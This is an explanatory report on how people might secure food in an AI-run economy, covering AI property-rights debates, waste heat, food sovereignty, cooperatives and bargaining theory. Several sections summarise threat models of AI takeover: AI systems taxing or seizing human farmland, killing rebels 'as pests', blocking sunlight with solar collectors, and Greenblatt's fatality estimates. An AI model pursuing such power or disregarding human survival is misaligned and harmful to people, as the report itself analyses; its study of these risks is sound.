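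In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), Filan objected that AI systems could agree to cut out only those who produce nothing, so the productive ones would have no reason to worry. Assadi, who works for Mechanize, replied that today's productive AI systems will one day be obsolete too, and will then want their savings to be safe. Filan suggested that engineers might keep upgrading AI systems in ways that are impossible for human brains. Assadi asked why people could not be upgraded as well, perhaps as digital emulations. That might rescue the argument, but it would do little to reassure anyone who wants to remain a biological human and will still need food.

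Assadi's historical evidence is also weaker than it looks. He told Filan that when the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories after 1917, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, and the people who lost their property included the peasants and managers that production depended on. An economy run by AI systems would not depend on its human shareholders for production.

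### Protecting each other's property and not ours

AI systems could value property rights without extending them to people. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares this to a farmer taking eggs from his hens, which nobody sees as evidence that he would steal from his neighbours. AI systems might also be able to inspect one another's minds, in which case they would not need to judge one another's honesty by how they treated humans.

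*Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* adds that AI systems would be more tempted to take land from humans than from each other. A field taken from a human could become far more productive, but one taken from another AI system would gain much less, because two AI systems can share their improvements. Robbing humans therefore need not lead to further robberies. Simon Lermen warns in *On Owning Galaxies* of a different danger, that a much more intelligent AI could persuade people to sign away their property in a legally valid contract.

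Assadi answers that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so inspecting minds may not show whom to trust. He agrees that his argument fails if a single AI system becomes dominant, since it would have nobody to reassure. He put the chance of an explosive software-driven takeoff, which could produce such a system, at 5 to 10%. He thinks people would be in more danger if a powerful and clearly separate society of AI systems appeared suddenly than if many kinds of AI system gradually joined mixed organisations.

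Caplan argues that even a small danger could add up if AI minds resemble human ones and run much faster. Suppose the risk of a violent break with humans is 0.1% in each 30-year generation as ems experience it. At 1,000 times human speed, ems live through 1,000 generations in 30 calendar years, and the total risk is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If the em era lasts only two years, as Hanson thinks it might, the total risk is about 6%. The calculation assumes that the risk per generation doesn't fall as humans and ems get used to each other. Caplan expects it to rise as ems develop a separate identity.

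The case for shared law also counts against some plans for self-supply. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* warns that an obvious dividing line would make it easier for the powerful to agree on whom to rob and to believe that the robbery would stop there. It therefore advises against separate laws for humans and robots, and favours trade and friendship between them. The human reservation that Korinek and Stiglitz proposed would draw such a line in law, because only humans could own the land inside it. AI systems would also have fewer reasons to defend an enclave that traded little with them. People who bought food from AI-run farms and held shares alongside AI investors would be harder to single out, although human bodies would still be easy to tell apart from machines.

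## The case that separation would not protect anyone

A clear legal boundary around a human reservation might make its residents easier to rob. A bleaker argument is that no boundary would help, because an enclave survives only while more powerful neighbours tolerate it. Those neighbours could take its land by law or by force, or ruin its harvests from a distance.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which nearly everyone dies although nobody set out to kill humanity. Around 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons, and they soon outnumber humans as producers, consumers and voters. In one region after another, solar panels and other equipment for machines replace crops because they earn more. Food runs short, and pollution that does not affect machines poisons people. Some people rebel, and machines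 kill them "as pests". Most of the others starve within a few years.

Critch, a computer scientist, and Tsimerman, a mathematician, present this as a possibility to avoid and do not estimate how likely it is. The story also leaves out how a farmer who refused to sell would lose his land.

### Taxing people off their land

Governments now depend heavily on taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that such a tax could raise as a share of national output:

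s / (1 + εs)

Here, s is labour's share of output, and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, the limit is about 46% of output when labour earns 60% of it, but only about 5% when labour earns 5%. A government in that position would need to tax something else, and land is an obvious candidate.

Even a tax that took the full rental value of all land would not necessarily force out the smallholder from the earlier example. He would owe 10 and harvest only 1, but if there is one such plot per person and the government shares the revenue equally, he would get 10 back and could stay. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, tax revenue does go to people in equal payments.

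Some people in online discussions of AI fear that a digital majority would keep the tax revenue. If 8 trillion AI systems and 8 billion people received equal shares, the smallholder would get back about 0.01 and would have to give up his plot. People in cities could face the same problem, since a flat might have room for several hundred server racks. AI voters could even choose such a tax in order to drive people out. A government could also remove farmers without the tax, by rezoning a valley for power generation and forcing them to sell their land.

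One reply is that people could pay the tax from shares that grow with the AI economy. This would not help a farmer whose only wealth is land, because a full land tax would also take the rent from any extra fields he leased out. Another reply, the deterrent Assadi relies on, is that taxing one group out of its property would frighten every other owner.

Sceptics answer with a comparison to pensioners. Young workers could vote to take retired people's savings, but they have reasons not to: they expect to retire themselves, care about their parents, and would find it hard to organise. Only the last reason would clearly apply to AI systems, and they might be much better at organising than people are.

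### Losing the power to make exceptions

A law exempting human farms from the tax would solve the smallholder's problem, but people would need enough political influence to pass it and keep it in force. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence over the economy, culture and the state together. A company made rich by AI can pay for lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and the resulting laws and public attitudes can make it richer.

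Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to control another may only move the problem. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, it gains power over them. An enclave that fed itself would avoid that form of dependence, but it would still need the state to protect its land, and it would have to persuade its children to stay. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people who don't use AI systems will find it harder to take part in social life as more of it passes through those systems.

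The argument's main evidence about the state comes from countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments tend to answer less to their citizens. Norway is one exception, having remained a democracy despite large oil revenues. People might also keep their votes for decades after losing most of their economic importance, which would give them time to write protection for farmland into a constitution.

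### Taking land by force

A strong enough neighbour could ignore the constitution. Today, a government that wants to evict farmers needs police or soldiers, who can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated forces would remove this check, and that AI surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grew. A few thousand people in a valley would have no realistic defence against such a government, or against AI systems acting for themselves.

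It is less clear why AI systems would attack. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AI systems seized nearly all power against their developers' intentions, about half of all people would die and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He expects some people to die because killing large numbers would help the takeover succeed, and others to die as a side effect of industrial growth. He thinks AI systems are unlikely to want to kill people for its own sake. Greenblatt describes these as low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, so the numbers mainly show how he ranks the dangers.

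An enclave might even attract violence. Cutting off food would not subdue people who grow their own, so AI systems that had not yet secured their power could see them as a threat.

John Clark Levin doubts that people would die passively as factories spread, because he thinks they would fight back. He expects a takeover to cause either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, an enclave would make little difference to survival, since most people would survive the first outcome without one and nobody would survive the second.

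### Sharing rivers, air and heat

Neighbours could ruin an enclave without entering it. A data centre upstream could take the river water for cooling, and a smelter upwind could poison the enclave's fields.

Heat would be harder to escape. Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat, whether it powers a tractor or a computer. The figures given by Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, allow a simple comparison with sunlight:

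1. Sunlight brings Earth about 5.47 million exajoules of energy a year (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). Earth reflects 30% and absorbs the other 3.83 million.
2. People use about 633 exajoules a year, so Earth absorbs roughly 6,050 times as much energy as people use.
3. Doubling 12 times multiplies a quantity by 4,096, and doubling 13 times multiplies it by 8,192. Human energy use would therefore match absorbed sunlight between the twelfth and thirteenth doublings.

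The heat would do serious damage before then. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the warming from the fact that a planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If waste heat equals a fraction x of absorbed sunlight, Earth's average temperature rises from 288 kelvin (15°C) to 288 × (1 + x)^(1/4). Combining this formula with the figures above gives:

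| Doublings of energy use | Use compared with today | Warming from waste heat alone |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 times | 0.8°C |
| 9 | 512 times | 6°C |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 11–12°C |
| 12 | 4,096 times | 40°C |

Nine doublings might be enough to destroy most farming. Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which rapid warming of about 6°C causes a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. At 12°C, heat stress could make large regions uninhabitable for people, and at about 42°C the planet could begin to lose its water. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, calculate that 12°C of warming would take about 2.2 × 10^16 watts, roughly 1,100 times today's energy use. This closely matches the table.

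How soon this could happen depends on how fast energy use grows. World energy use has grown by about 2% a year since the 1960s. At that rate, nine doublings would take just over 300 years; at 15% a year, the recent growth rate of data centres' power demand, they would take just over 40. But AI used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so total energy use could not grow at 15% a year until AI made up most of it. Nachtrieb and Smith expect AI to use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit if industry moved into space.

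For now, greenhouse gases are a far bigger danger to harvests than waste heat. Balbi and Lingam put today's waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, while the greenhouse gases people have released add 2.7 watts. If machines ran on coal or gas, their emissions could harm an enclave long before their waste heat did.

The amount of warming also depends on the source of power. Balbi and Lingam find that solar panels warm the planet because they absorb light that Earth would otherwise reflect, though *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) treats solar and wind power as safe because they redirect energy that Earth already receives. Ideal panels would cause about 30% as much warming as nuclear or fossil power supplying the same energy, and real panels would cause more. Solar power would also take up far more land, so it might displace farms before it overheated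 them.

### Relying on a little sunlight

The heat from machines gives their owners a reason to move them off Earth, and companies are already planning data centres in orbit. This might spare an enclave the heat and competition for land, but a large enough industry in space could block the enclave's sunlight.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines AI systems surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would mean giving up only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, but Yudkowsky argues that this small loss is no reason to expect them to leave one. He compares them to Bernard Arnault, who could give a stranger $77 of his $170 billion, about the same fraction, but will not do so unless he wants to.

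Farmers might get little warning. If the collectors doubled in number every year and blocked light evenly, they would block less than 1% of it seven years before completion, and half of it one year before.

Greenblatt agrees that AI systems with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would let them die. But he thinks sparing people would probably delay industrial growth by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources AI systems could eventually use. Even very slight concern for people might therefore be enough for AI systems to spare them. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* also guessed that keeping Earth livable would cause a delay of about a month.

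The disagreement is largely about whether AI systems would have that slight concern. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that they would have some such motive, while a reader who replied to him puts it at 10–15% at most. Nobody has evidence from AI systems with that much power. Even AI systems with slight concern might not act on it if several were competing and any that slowed down would fall behind.

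An AI system that spared people might still destroy their farms. Greenblatt notes that it might keep people alive in a shelter while it boiled the oceans and destroyed the biosphere. The survivors would then depend completely on AI-run supply.

### Protection from neglect and high prices

An enclave could be useful even though it could not defeat a powerful enemy. Suppose a region's last flour mill closes because AI customers do not buy flour. The closure is not an attempt to starve the nearby town, so nobody would have a reason to stop residents from feeding themselves with their own wheat and a small mill. Similarly, a farmer who owns his land outright can turn down offers from AI buyers.

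This kind of protection would matter most in a gradual decline like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, provided courts still enforced property rights. But a machine economy that grew large enough could overheat an enclave or block its sunlight, even without any intent to harm it. Preventing that would take laws or agreements covering the whole planet.

The table below applies these arguments to each safeguard. "Shares" means a broad mix of investments other than land.

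| Threat | Stockpile | Standby capacity | Enclave | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run supply fails for a few months | Yes | Yes, with a stockpile to last until harvest | Yes | No, if there is no food to buy |
| Businesses stop serving human customers | Until it runs out | Yes, while inputs last | Yes, while inputs last | Only if owners can pay someone to resume supply |
| Machines bid up the price of farmland | Until it runs out | Yes, if owners keep the land | Yes, if owners keep the land | Yes, if returns keep up with food prices |
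| Government taxes land at its value to machines | Until it runs out | Only with an exemption or rebate | Only with an exemption or rebate | Yes, if returns cover the tax |
| Government rezones or seizes farmland | Until it runs out | No | No | Yes, if food is still for sale and the state respects shares |
| A much stronger force attacks | Only if hidden, and only for a time | No | No | No |
| Heat, pollution or lost sunlight ruins harvests | Until it runs out | No | No | Only while someone sells food grown indoors |

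## Food sovereignty and cooperative ownership

Supporters of food sovereignty see control over food, and over the land, water and seed it comes from, as a right. They therefore don't want the decision to hold farmland to depend on whether it is the safest way to secure food. By that test, a smallholder might lease out his field if rent were a more reliable way to feed himself, and a shareholder might buy a field if dividends no longer covered food.

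### From the World Food Summit to the United Nations

La Via Campesina ("the peasant way") is a federation of about 180 organisations of farmers, farm workers and indigenous peoples in 81 countries. It brought the idea of food sovereignty to the 1996 World Food Summit in Rome. Governments there were discussing food security, which they defined as everyone being able, at all times, to get and afford enough safe and nutritious food. Via Campesina's *The Right to Produce and Access to Land* (1996) called for food sovereignty, which it defined as the right of "each nation" to keep growing its own staple foods and to get better at it.

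A city that bought all its food from cheap, reliable AI-run farms abroad would have food security but no food sovereignty. Food sovereignty doesn't guarantee food security, because a village that controlled its own fields and seed could still go hungry after a hailstorm.

One of the food sovereignty movement's main grievances was that rich countries exported grain for less than it cost to grow. Farmers in poorer countries could not compete, and once they gave up, their countries depended on imports even if the price later rose. Cheap food from AI-run farms could put human growers out of business in the same way, without anyone intending to make people dependent.

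A manifesto published by Common Dreams (2021) credits La Via Campesina with coining the term "food sovereignty". In *Food sovereignty* (2014), the anthropologist Marc Edelman traced it further back, to a Mexican government food programme of the early 1980s.

In 2007, more than 500 people from over 80 countries met in Mali to work out what the food sovereignty movement wanted. The declaration of Nyéléni (2007) gives the right to food sovereignty to "peoples" rather than to nations. It would put land, water, seeds and livestock under the control of those who produce food. It describes food sovereignty as "a form of 'insurance'" that helps communities recover from disasters and conflicts, but most of the declaration is about other goals, such as living wages, equality between men and women, and a future for young people in the countryside.

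Women at the Nyéléni meeting wrote in their *Women's Declaration on Food Sovereignty* (2007) that they were helping to create "a new right". Claeys (2013) argued that La Via Campesina had claimed food sovereignty as a collective right, which a people holds together, and that it could become a recognised human right.

In December 2018, the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on the rights of peasants by 121 votes to 8, with 54 abstentions; the United States and Britain voted against it. Article 15 gives peasants the right to determine their own food and agriculture systems, and notes that many states recognise this as the right to food sovereignty. The food sovereignty movement's latest agenda, Nyéléni (2026), relies on Article 17, which covers access to land, a say in decisions about it, protection from illegal eviction and the return of stolen land.

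The UN declaration does not bind governments, so a farmer facing eviction generally needs a national law to rely on in court. Even a constitutional provision may change little. Ecuador's 2008 constitution made food sovereignty a duty of the state, but Patrick Clark (2016) found in *Can the State Foster Food Sovereignty?* that farm policy had changed much less than the constitution. A right to food sovereignty could still give people a legal argument for exempting their farms from a land tax, or for refusing to let a company rezone a valley. That right would help them much less if, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the state no longer had any reason to listen to them.

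### What the movement wants from farm technology

European Coordination Via Campesina (ECVC), the European branch of La Via Campesina, accepts that digital tools can help farmers share knowledge and adapt to a changing climate. Its *The challenges digitalisation brings to peasant agroecology* (2025) makes 25 recommendations for keeping those tools under the control of farmers who practise agroecology (farming that works with natural processes and local knowledge) and other farmers. ECVC wants farm algorithms to be free and open to everyone, with no patents or digital locks. It also wants farmers to own their data, and governments to support open-source machines that farmers can adapt and repair. Rules like these could have spared John Deere's customers years of dependence on its dealers' software.

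Publishing an algorithm helps most when people can understand how it works. Engineers could study and rebuild the fairly simple statistical models that run South Korea's waterworks. But a farmer with the complete code of a large neural network might still not know why it recommended one sowing date over another.

In October 2025, more than 130 delegates from 33 African countries met in Addis Ababa, according to The Cooperator News' *Pan-African Declaration Charts Bold New Path for Africa's Digital Future* (2025). They agreed to the *Pan-African Declaration on the Future of Biodigital Technologies in Food and Agriculture* (2025) from the Alliance for Food Sovereignty in Africa (AFSA). The delegates said that AI and digital platforms repeat colonial patterns of extraction and surveillance, and that Africa should use new technologies only where they advance food sovereignty and agroecology.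 This test is stricter than the European one because a tool would have to serve the movement's aims as well as leave farmers in control.

The third Nyéléni forum had met a month earlier in Kandy, Sri Lanka. *The Kandy Declaration* reports that more than 700 delegates from over 100 countries attended. RIPESS Europe, a network of solidarity-economy groups, lists "digital and genetic enclosure" among the things the forum's declaration opposes. The phrase means private control over data and genes that people used to share.

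In the forum's agenda, which followed in May 2026, Nyéléni describes a "digital colonialism" in which companies collect data from farms and communities and turn it into private assets. The movement plans to work with digital-rights groups to stop agribusiness capturing farmers' data, and to build community-owned digital infrastructure. Tica Moreno of the World March of Women, quoted by Tricontinental (2026), argued at a separate meeting in November 2025 that people and their governments should direct how technology develops, instead of merely using AI models that others have built.

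Such infrastructure might look like the Farm Hack Box, a small computer that stores a farm's maps and records, works without the internet, can run on solar power and belongs outright to the farm. Dorn Cox of the farmers' network Farm Hack describes it in *Whose Intelligence?* (2026), a guest column for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Cox suggests that before adopting any tool, communities ask, among other things, whether they can see how it works and whether they can stop using it and take their knowledge with them.

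These questions are similar to the test for human-held property. The village whose pump needed a monthly licence would have failed them. But the box contains chips that no village can make, so its owners would control their records only as long as they could repair or replace it.

The food sovereignty movement mainly opposes large companies, and it addresses most of its demands to governments that could regulate them. It would need other means against AI systems that owned companies themselves or made up most of the electorate.

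### Who decides, how cities eat and who may export

Edelman complained that writers on food sovereignty rarely say whether the sovereign is the nation, the region, the village or "the people". Suppose a village wants to keep its river for irrigation, and the national parliament votes to use the water to cool data centres. Both can claim to exercise the people's right to decide. Edelman also asked who would enforce limits on farm size or long-distance trade, and found the available proposals inadequate.

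The movement has moved away from its original position that the right to food sovereignty belongs to "each nation". In its 2026 agenda, Nyéléni reaffirms local control and rejects attempts by nationalists and protectionists to take over the idea. It also demands that no one use indigenous peoples' land without their free and informed consent. This would protect some communities against their own governments, but most villages would still have no clear way to settle a dispute with the national government. The problem would be worse if AI systems counted as people and outnumbered biological humans, because a right held by "the people" would then do little to protect biological humans.

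Feeding cities is another difficulty. Henry Bernstein (2014), in *Food sovereignty via the 'peasant way'*, doubted that small farmers could grow enough beyond their own needs to feed everyone who does not farm. If each farming household can feed itself and two others, a third of all households must farm, whereas in rich countries only a few per cent of workers do.

Jan Douwe van der Ploeg argued in *Peasant-driven agricultural growth and food sovereignty* (2014) that small farmers can raise output a great deal when they have secure land and decent prices. The food sovereignty movement also wants land for poor city-dwellers to grow food on, and local markets that connect towns with nearby farms. Much of the gain on small farms comes from putting more labour into each hectare, so it doesn't free people to live in cities. This matters less if AI takes people's jobs and leaves plenty of spare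 labour, but former office workers would still need land and several years to learn how to use it. National self-sufficiency studies address the separate question of whether a whole country has enough farmland.

Some farmers would rather sell abroad, and many small farmers and farm workers depend on export crops, as Kim Burnett and Sophia Murphy (2014) point out in *What place for international trade in food sovereignty?* The economist Bina Agarwal (2014) writes in *Food sovereignty, food security and democratic choice* that some smallholders would choose to grow cash crops instead of food, and others to stop farming. In a 2003 Indian government survey, about 40% of farmers said they would prefer another occupation. A food sovereignty movement that speaks for farmers has to decide what to do when they want something different from what it advocates.

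The Nyéléni movement says it opposes the current rules of trade, not trade itself. Its 2007 declaration supports trade that gives everyone a just income, and its 2026 agenda calls trade a basic activity of every society. Nyéléni wants governments to leave free-trade agreements, put regional markets before global ones and keep the freedom to support local food production. A maize farmer might do well under those rules, but a coffee grower whose customers live on another continent probably would not.

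Agarwal suggested that small farmers could cooperate voluntarily. In *Can group farms outperform individual family farms?* (2018), she later compared group farms with individual ones in two Indian states. In Kerala, groups of women who leased and worked land together produced much more per hectare than individual farmers. Groups in Telangana produced less, but earned about the same net return because they saved on hired labour.

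### How a cooperative protects what it owns

A cooperative is a business that belongs to the people who use it, such as the farmers who deliver grain to a mill or the households that buy power from a grid. Three features make it harder to take over than an ordinary company.

Each member of a cooperative has one vote, however much they invest or buy. A buyer can take control of an ordinary company by acquiring 51% of its voting shares, but to control a cooperative of 1,000 members, the buyer would have to persuade 501 of them. A data centre that used more electricity than all the households in the county combined would have one vote in the local power cooperative, the same as any other member.

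This protection depends on who can join. If AI systems could become members, a company could enrol 2,000 of them in the 1,000-member cooperative and win every vote. To stay human-held, a cooperative would have to restrict membership to biological people, and the law would have to allow this.

Indivisible reserves are savings that a cooperative's members can never share out. Suppose 1,000 households have each paid $2,000 into a mill and silo, and an AI-run company offers $30 million for them. If the members can divide the proceeds, each gets $30,000 and may well vote to sell. If the reserves are indivisible, each gets back only the original $2,000, and the other $28 million goes to other cooperatives or to a public purpose. Members then have little to gain from selling, even for $300 million.

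In broad terms, Italian law requires cooperatives to put at least 30% of each year's profit into reserves, and those that receive the main tax advantages cannot distribute these reserves to members. If such a cooperative closes, what is left goes to a fund that supports other cooperatives.

Cooperatives can also directly restrict selling out, by requiring two-thirds of all members to approve a sale or by allowing members to pass on their stake only to another user. But these limits make it harder to raise money. Outside investors have little reason to buy a stake that carries no extra votes and cannot rise in value, and a member close to retirement may prefer a payout now to a new silo that will last 40 years.

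Cooperative ownership rules last only as long as the law supports them. In Britain, a 1986 law allowed building societies, mortgage lenders owned by their savers and borrowers, to become ordinary companies. Most of the largest had converted by 2000, often after members voted to convert in return for free shares.

### Land trusts and the price of a promise

A community land trust is a non-profit organisation that owns land and leases it to households, often for 99 years. The household owns the house or barn on the land and can sell it, usually at a price set by a formula in the lease. Residents elect part of the trust's board. Terre de Liens, a French organisation, applies a similar principle to farms. It raises money from thousands of small savers and donors, buys farms, lets them to farmers and promises not to resell the land.

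A trust can also protect a farm without buying all of it. The Vermont Land Trust pays some farmers for an option to buy their land at its farming value if they try to sell it to someone who won't farm it. The invented wheat field from earlier earns $300 a hectare in yearly rent as farmland and $5,000 as a solar site. If buyers expect a 4% return, a hectare is worth 300 ÷ 0.04 = $7,500 to a farmer and 5,000 ÷ 0.04 = $125,000 to the solar company. With the option, the trust could buy it for $7,500 if the owner tried to sell to the solar company.

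The owner gives up a possible gain of $117,500 a hectare, so the trust has to pay him for his promise. The payment will be smaller if the trust acts before the solar companies arrive, when the same field might sell for $10,000 and the promise would cost about $2,500. Laws on who may own farmland have a similar aim, but they apply to every owner and a later parliament can repeal them. A trust's option is a contract with one owner, and the trust can enforce it only if it still has $7,500 a hectare to spend when it exercises the option.

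Neither arrangement protects land from creditors. In 1969, civil rights activists in Georgia founded New Communities, usually considered the first community land trust in the United States. It held nearly 6,000 acres (about 2,300 hectares) for Black farmers. After several years of drought and trouble getting emergency loans from the US Department of Agriculture, it could not pay its debts and lost the land to foreclosure in 1985. In 2009 it won about $12 million in a discrimination settlement with the government, but it did not get the original farm back. A trust could refuse to ever mortgage its land, but its farmers would then find it harder to borrow for seed and machinery.

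### Rural electric cooperatives

In 1935, about one American farm in ten had electricity from the grid. Private utilities thought it would cost too much to run miles of line to so few customers. The federal government set up the Rural Electrification Administration that year to lend money to build the lines, and most of the borrowers were new cooperatives. Farmers typically paid $5 to join a cooperative and allowed the lines to cross their land.

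From 1944, the US government lent to rural electric cooperatives at 2% interest for up to 35 years. Over 35 years, a cooperative repaid about $40 a year for every $1,000 borrowed, compared with $69 at 6%. By the mid-1950s, more than nine in ten US farms had electricity. Members organised and ran the cooperatives, but they relied on cheap credit from a government that wanted their votes and crops. People who hope to build similar institutions against dependence on AI may find it easier to borrow while governments still need them.

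Nearly 900 electric cooperatives serve about 42 million people in 48 states, according to their trade body, the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association. Their lines cover more than half of the US by land area. These cooperatives are probably the largest example in the rich world of people jointly owning the supply of a biological necessity.

Electric cooperatives in the United States own a larger share of their power lines than of their power supply. They sell around 12% of the electricity Americans buy but generate only about 5% of the national total, or roughly two-fifths of what they sell. They buy the rest from federal dams, private companies and wholesale markets. About 60 larger cooperatives, each owned by a group of local ones, own most of the cooperatives' power stations. The local cooperatives usually sign contracts, often lasting decades, to buy nearly all their power from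 the larger one.

Power supply contracts can leave a community with little control over its own supply. Kit Carson Electric Cooperative, in Taos, New Mexico, wanted to build more solar power, but its contract with Tri-State limited local generation to 5% of its needs. Kit Carson co-owned Tri-State with more than 40 other cooperatives. It left Tri-State in 2016, and the exit fee was $37 million, or more than $1,000 per member. By 2022, it had enough solar panels to meet all its daytime demand on a sunny day.

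Relying on the market can be even more expensive. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, power stations froze and the wholesale price of electricity reached $9,000 a megawatt-hour, hundreds of times its usual level. Brazos Electric, which supplied 16 local cooperatives, owned generators, but they could not meet its members' needs when other suppliers were short of power too. It received bills of about $2.1 billion for a few days of power, filed for bankruptcy, and later agreed to sell its power stations.

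Few members take part in running these cooperatives. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for local ownership, reported in *Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?* (2016) that turnout in board elections was below 10% at 72% of them. Some members may skip voting because they are satisfied. But at Pedernales Electric Cooperative in Texas, the largest in the country, a committee chosen by the directors nominated the candidates for the board, and for years members had no real choice of candidates. Members had the legal power to remove their directors, but they used it only after members sued and newspapers exposed extravagant spending in 2007. The cooperative then opened its elections, and a jury later convicted its former general manager of diverting its money.

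### Why a pasta cooperative sold itself

About 1,100 wheat growers in and around North Dakota founded Dakota Growers Pasta in the early 1990s. They grew durum, the hard wheat used for pasta, and wanted some of the profit from milling it. Each share a member bought carried the right and the duty to deliver one bushel a year to the cooperative's plant in Carrington.

The duty to deliver wheat became a burden when wet weather and a fungal disease ruined much of the region's durum. Members who had too little to deliver had to buy wheat elsewhere or pay the cooperative to buy it. The cooperative also wanted capital from people who did not grow wheat. In 2002, members voted to turn the cooperative into an ordinary company, which ended the delivery duty and allowed outsiders to invest.

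Viterra, a Canadian grain company, bought Dakota Growers Pasta in 2010 for about $240 million. Viterra had grown out of a farmers' cooperative, the Saskatchewan Wheat Pool. The Pool sold shares to outside investors in 1996, partly because it owed large sums to members who were about to retire. Viterra sold the pasta business to the American food company Post Holdings in 2014 for $370 million.

The growers were not cheated, and many were probably glad of the money. The reserves were divisible, so a sale paid the owners directly, and after 2002 a grower's vote depended on how many shares he held. Growers who wanted to keep the mill could not stop the others from selling it.

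## Whether being able to feed oneself improves the bargain

A flour mill can limit what a town pays for flour even if the town never runs it. If residents can mill their own wheat, a supplier that wants their business cannot charge much more than the milling would cost them. Bargaining theory supports this, but it also shows that some farms and mills would not lower the price at all.

### The price of food with and without a farm

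Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 for a year's food, and an AI-run supplier can produce it for 1. Trade then creates a gain of 99. If the buyer has no other source of food and she and the supplier split the gain equally, each gets 49.5 and the price is 1 + 49.5 = 50.5. This assumes a single supplier, or several acting together. Competing suppliers would undercut one another until the price was close to 1.

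Now suppose the buyer owns a farm and can grow the same food at a cost of 10. Without the supplier, she would still be 100 − 10 = 90 better off than with no food. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers will settle on the deal that maximises the product of their gains, measured against what each would get without a deal. At a price of p, the buyer gains (100 − p) − 90 = 10 − p, and the supplier gains p − 1. The product (10 − p) × (p − 1) is largest halfway between 1 and 10, so the price is 5.5. If growing her own food costs her 60, the price is halfway between 1 and 60, or 30.5, so even a very inefficient farm seems to help.

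Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, examined which fallback belongs in Nash's formula by modelling bargaining as two sides taking turns to make offers. Their approach leads to the outside-option principle, under which an alternative that a bargainer can take only by ending the talks does not affect the deal unless it is better than what she would get by staying.

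If the buyer's own farm produces at a cost of 60, the supplier has no reason to believe she would turn down a price of 50.5 to rely on it, so the price stays at 50.5. If her farm produces at a cost of 10, the threat is believable, but the supplier only has to match that cost, so the price falls only to 10.

### Eating during the dispute

The right calculation depends on whether the buyer can eat her own food while bargaining. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives the example of wage talks during a strike. The fallback in Nash's formula should then be what the workers and the employer each receive during the strike, because neither has left the talks.

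Like strikers with another income, the residents of an enclave can bargain for as long as they like, because they grow food anyway. The lower prices of 5.5 and 30.5 are therefore the better prediction for them. The owner of standby land has to plough, sow and commit to a season of farming, which is closer to leaving the talks. An enclave therefore has the stronger position at the same production cost. But if its residents accept the cheap food and stop farming, they will have only standby land when the contract comes up for renewal.

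Standby land helps its owner more if something other than the bargainers, such as a new law or a long power failure, might end the talks. Binmore and colleagues show that when both sides worry more about such a breakdown than about delay, Nash's formula includes what each would have afterwards. A farm that produces at 60 would then bring the price down to 30.5, even though its owner would never choose to leave the talks and use it.

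*An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) reports a laboratory test in which the outside-option principle predicted deals well compared with the usual practice of putting every alternative into Nash's formula. The participants were not bargaining for a year's food, so the histories of people who had land to fall back on are a harder test of the principle.

The principle also depends on the rules of the negotiation. It assumes that the buyer can leave only after refusing an offer from the supplier, which gives the supplier a last chance to keep her. If she can leave as soon as the supplier refuses her own offer, as in a quick deal by telephone, the theory allows several outcomes, which differ in whether the supplier believes her when she says an offer is final. Automated trading might be more like a telephone deal than like haggling in a bazaar.

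### Hunger and patience

An equal split assumes that both sides can wait equally well. When offers follow one another quickly, the buyer's share of the gain in the model is

r_s / (r_b + r_s)

where r_b and r_s are the discount rates of the buyer and the supplier, which measure how much each loses by waiting. If the buyer is hungry and her rate is three times the supplier's, she gets a quarter of the gain, or 24.75, and pays 75.25. If her rate is nine times as high, she pays 90.1.

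The farm that produces food at a cost of 60 helps a hungry buyer by capping the price she pays at 60, but it doesn't help a patient buyer. A stockpile makes the hungry buyer less desperate, which moves the price back towards 50.5 for as long as the food lasts.

The buyer is worst off if the supplier can commit to a single final offer. She would then pay up to 100 without a farm, and up to her own production cost with one. Binmore and colleagues doubt that bargainers can usually make such a commitment, because a supplier whose final offer is rejected would rather make another than lose the sale.

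| Buyer's own production cost | Price if she can produce during the talks | Price if she must leave the talks to produce | Price if the supplier can make a final offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot produce | 50.5 | 50.5 | 100 |
| 60 | 30.5 | 50.5 | 60 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 10 | 10 |

The first two price columns assume equal patience.

### Keeping unused capacity cheap and ready

A farm can therefore save its owner money without growing anything. If being able to grow food at a cost of 10 lowers the price she pays from 50.5 to 10, she saves 40.5 a year and could spend up to that much keeping the land and machinery ready.

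The relevant cost of production is the cost during a dispute, when the supplier might withhold the farm's inputs. If withholding them raised the cost from 10 to 60, a patient owner would be back to paying 50.5.

The supplier also has to know that the owner's stockpile would last until the harvest. If wheat takes nine months to grow and she has three months of food, she cannot carry out her threat to feed herself, however cheaply she could farm in a normal year.

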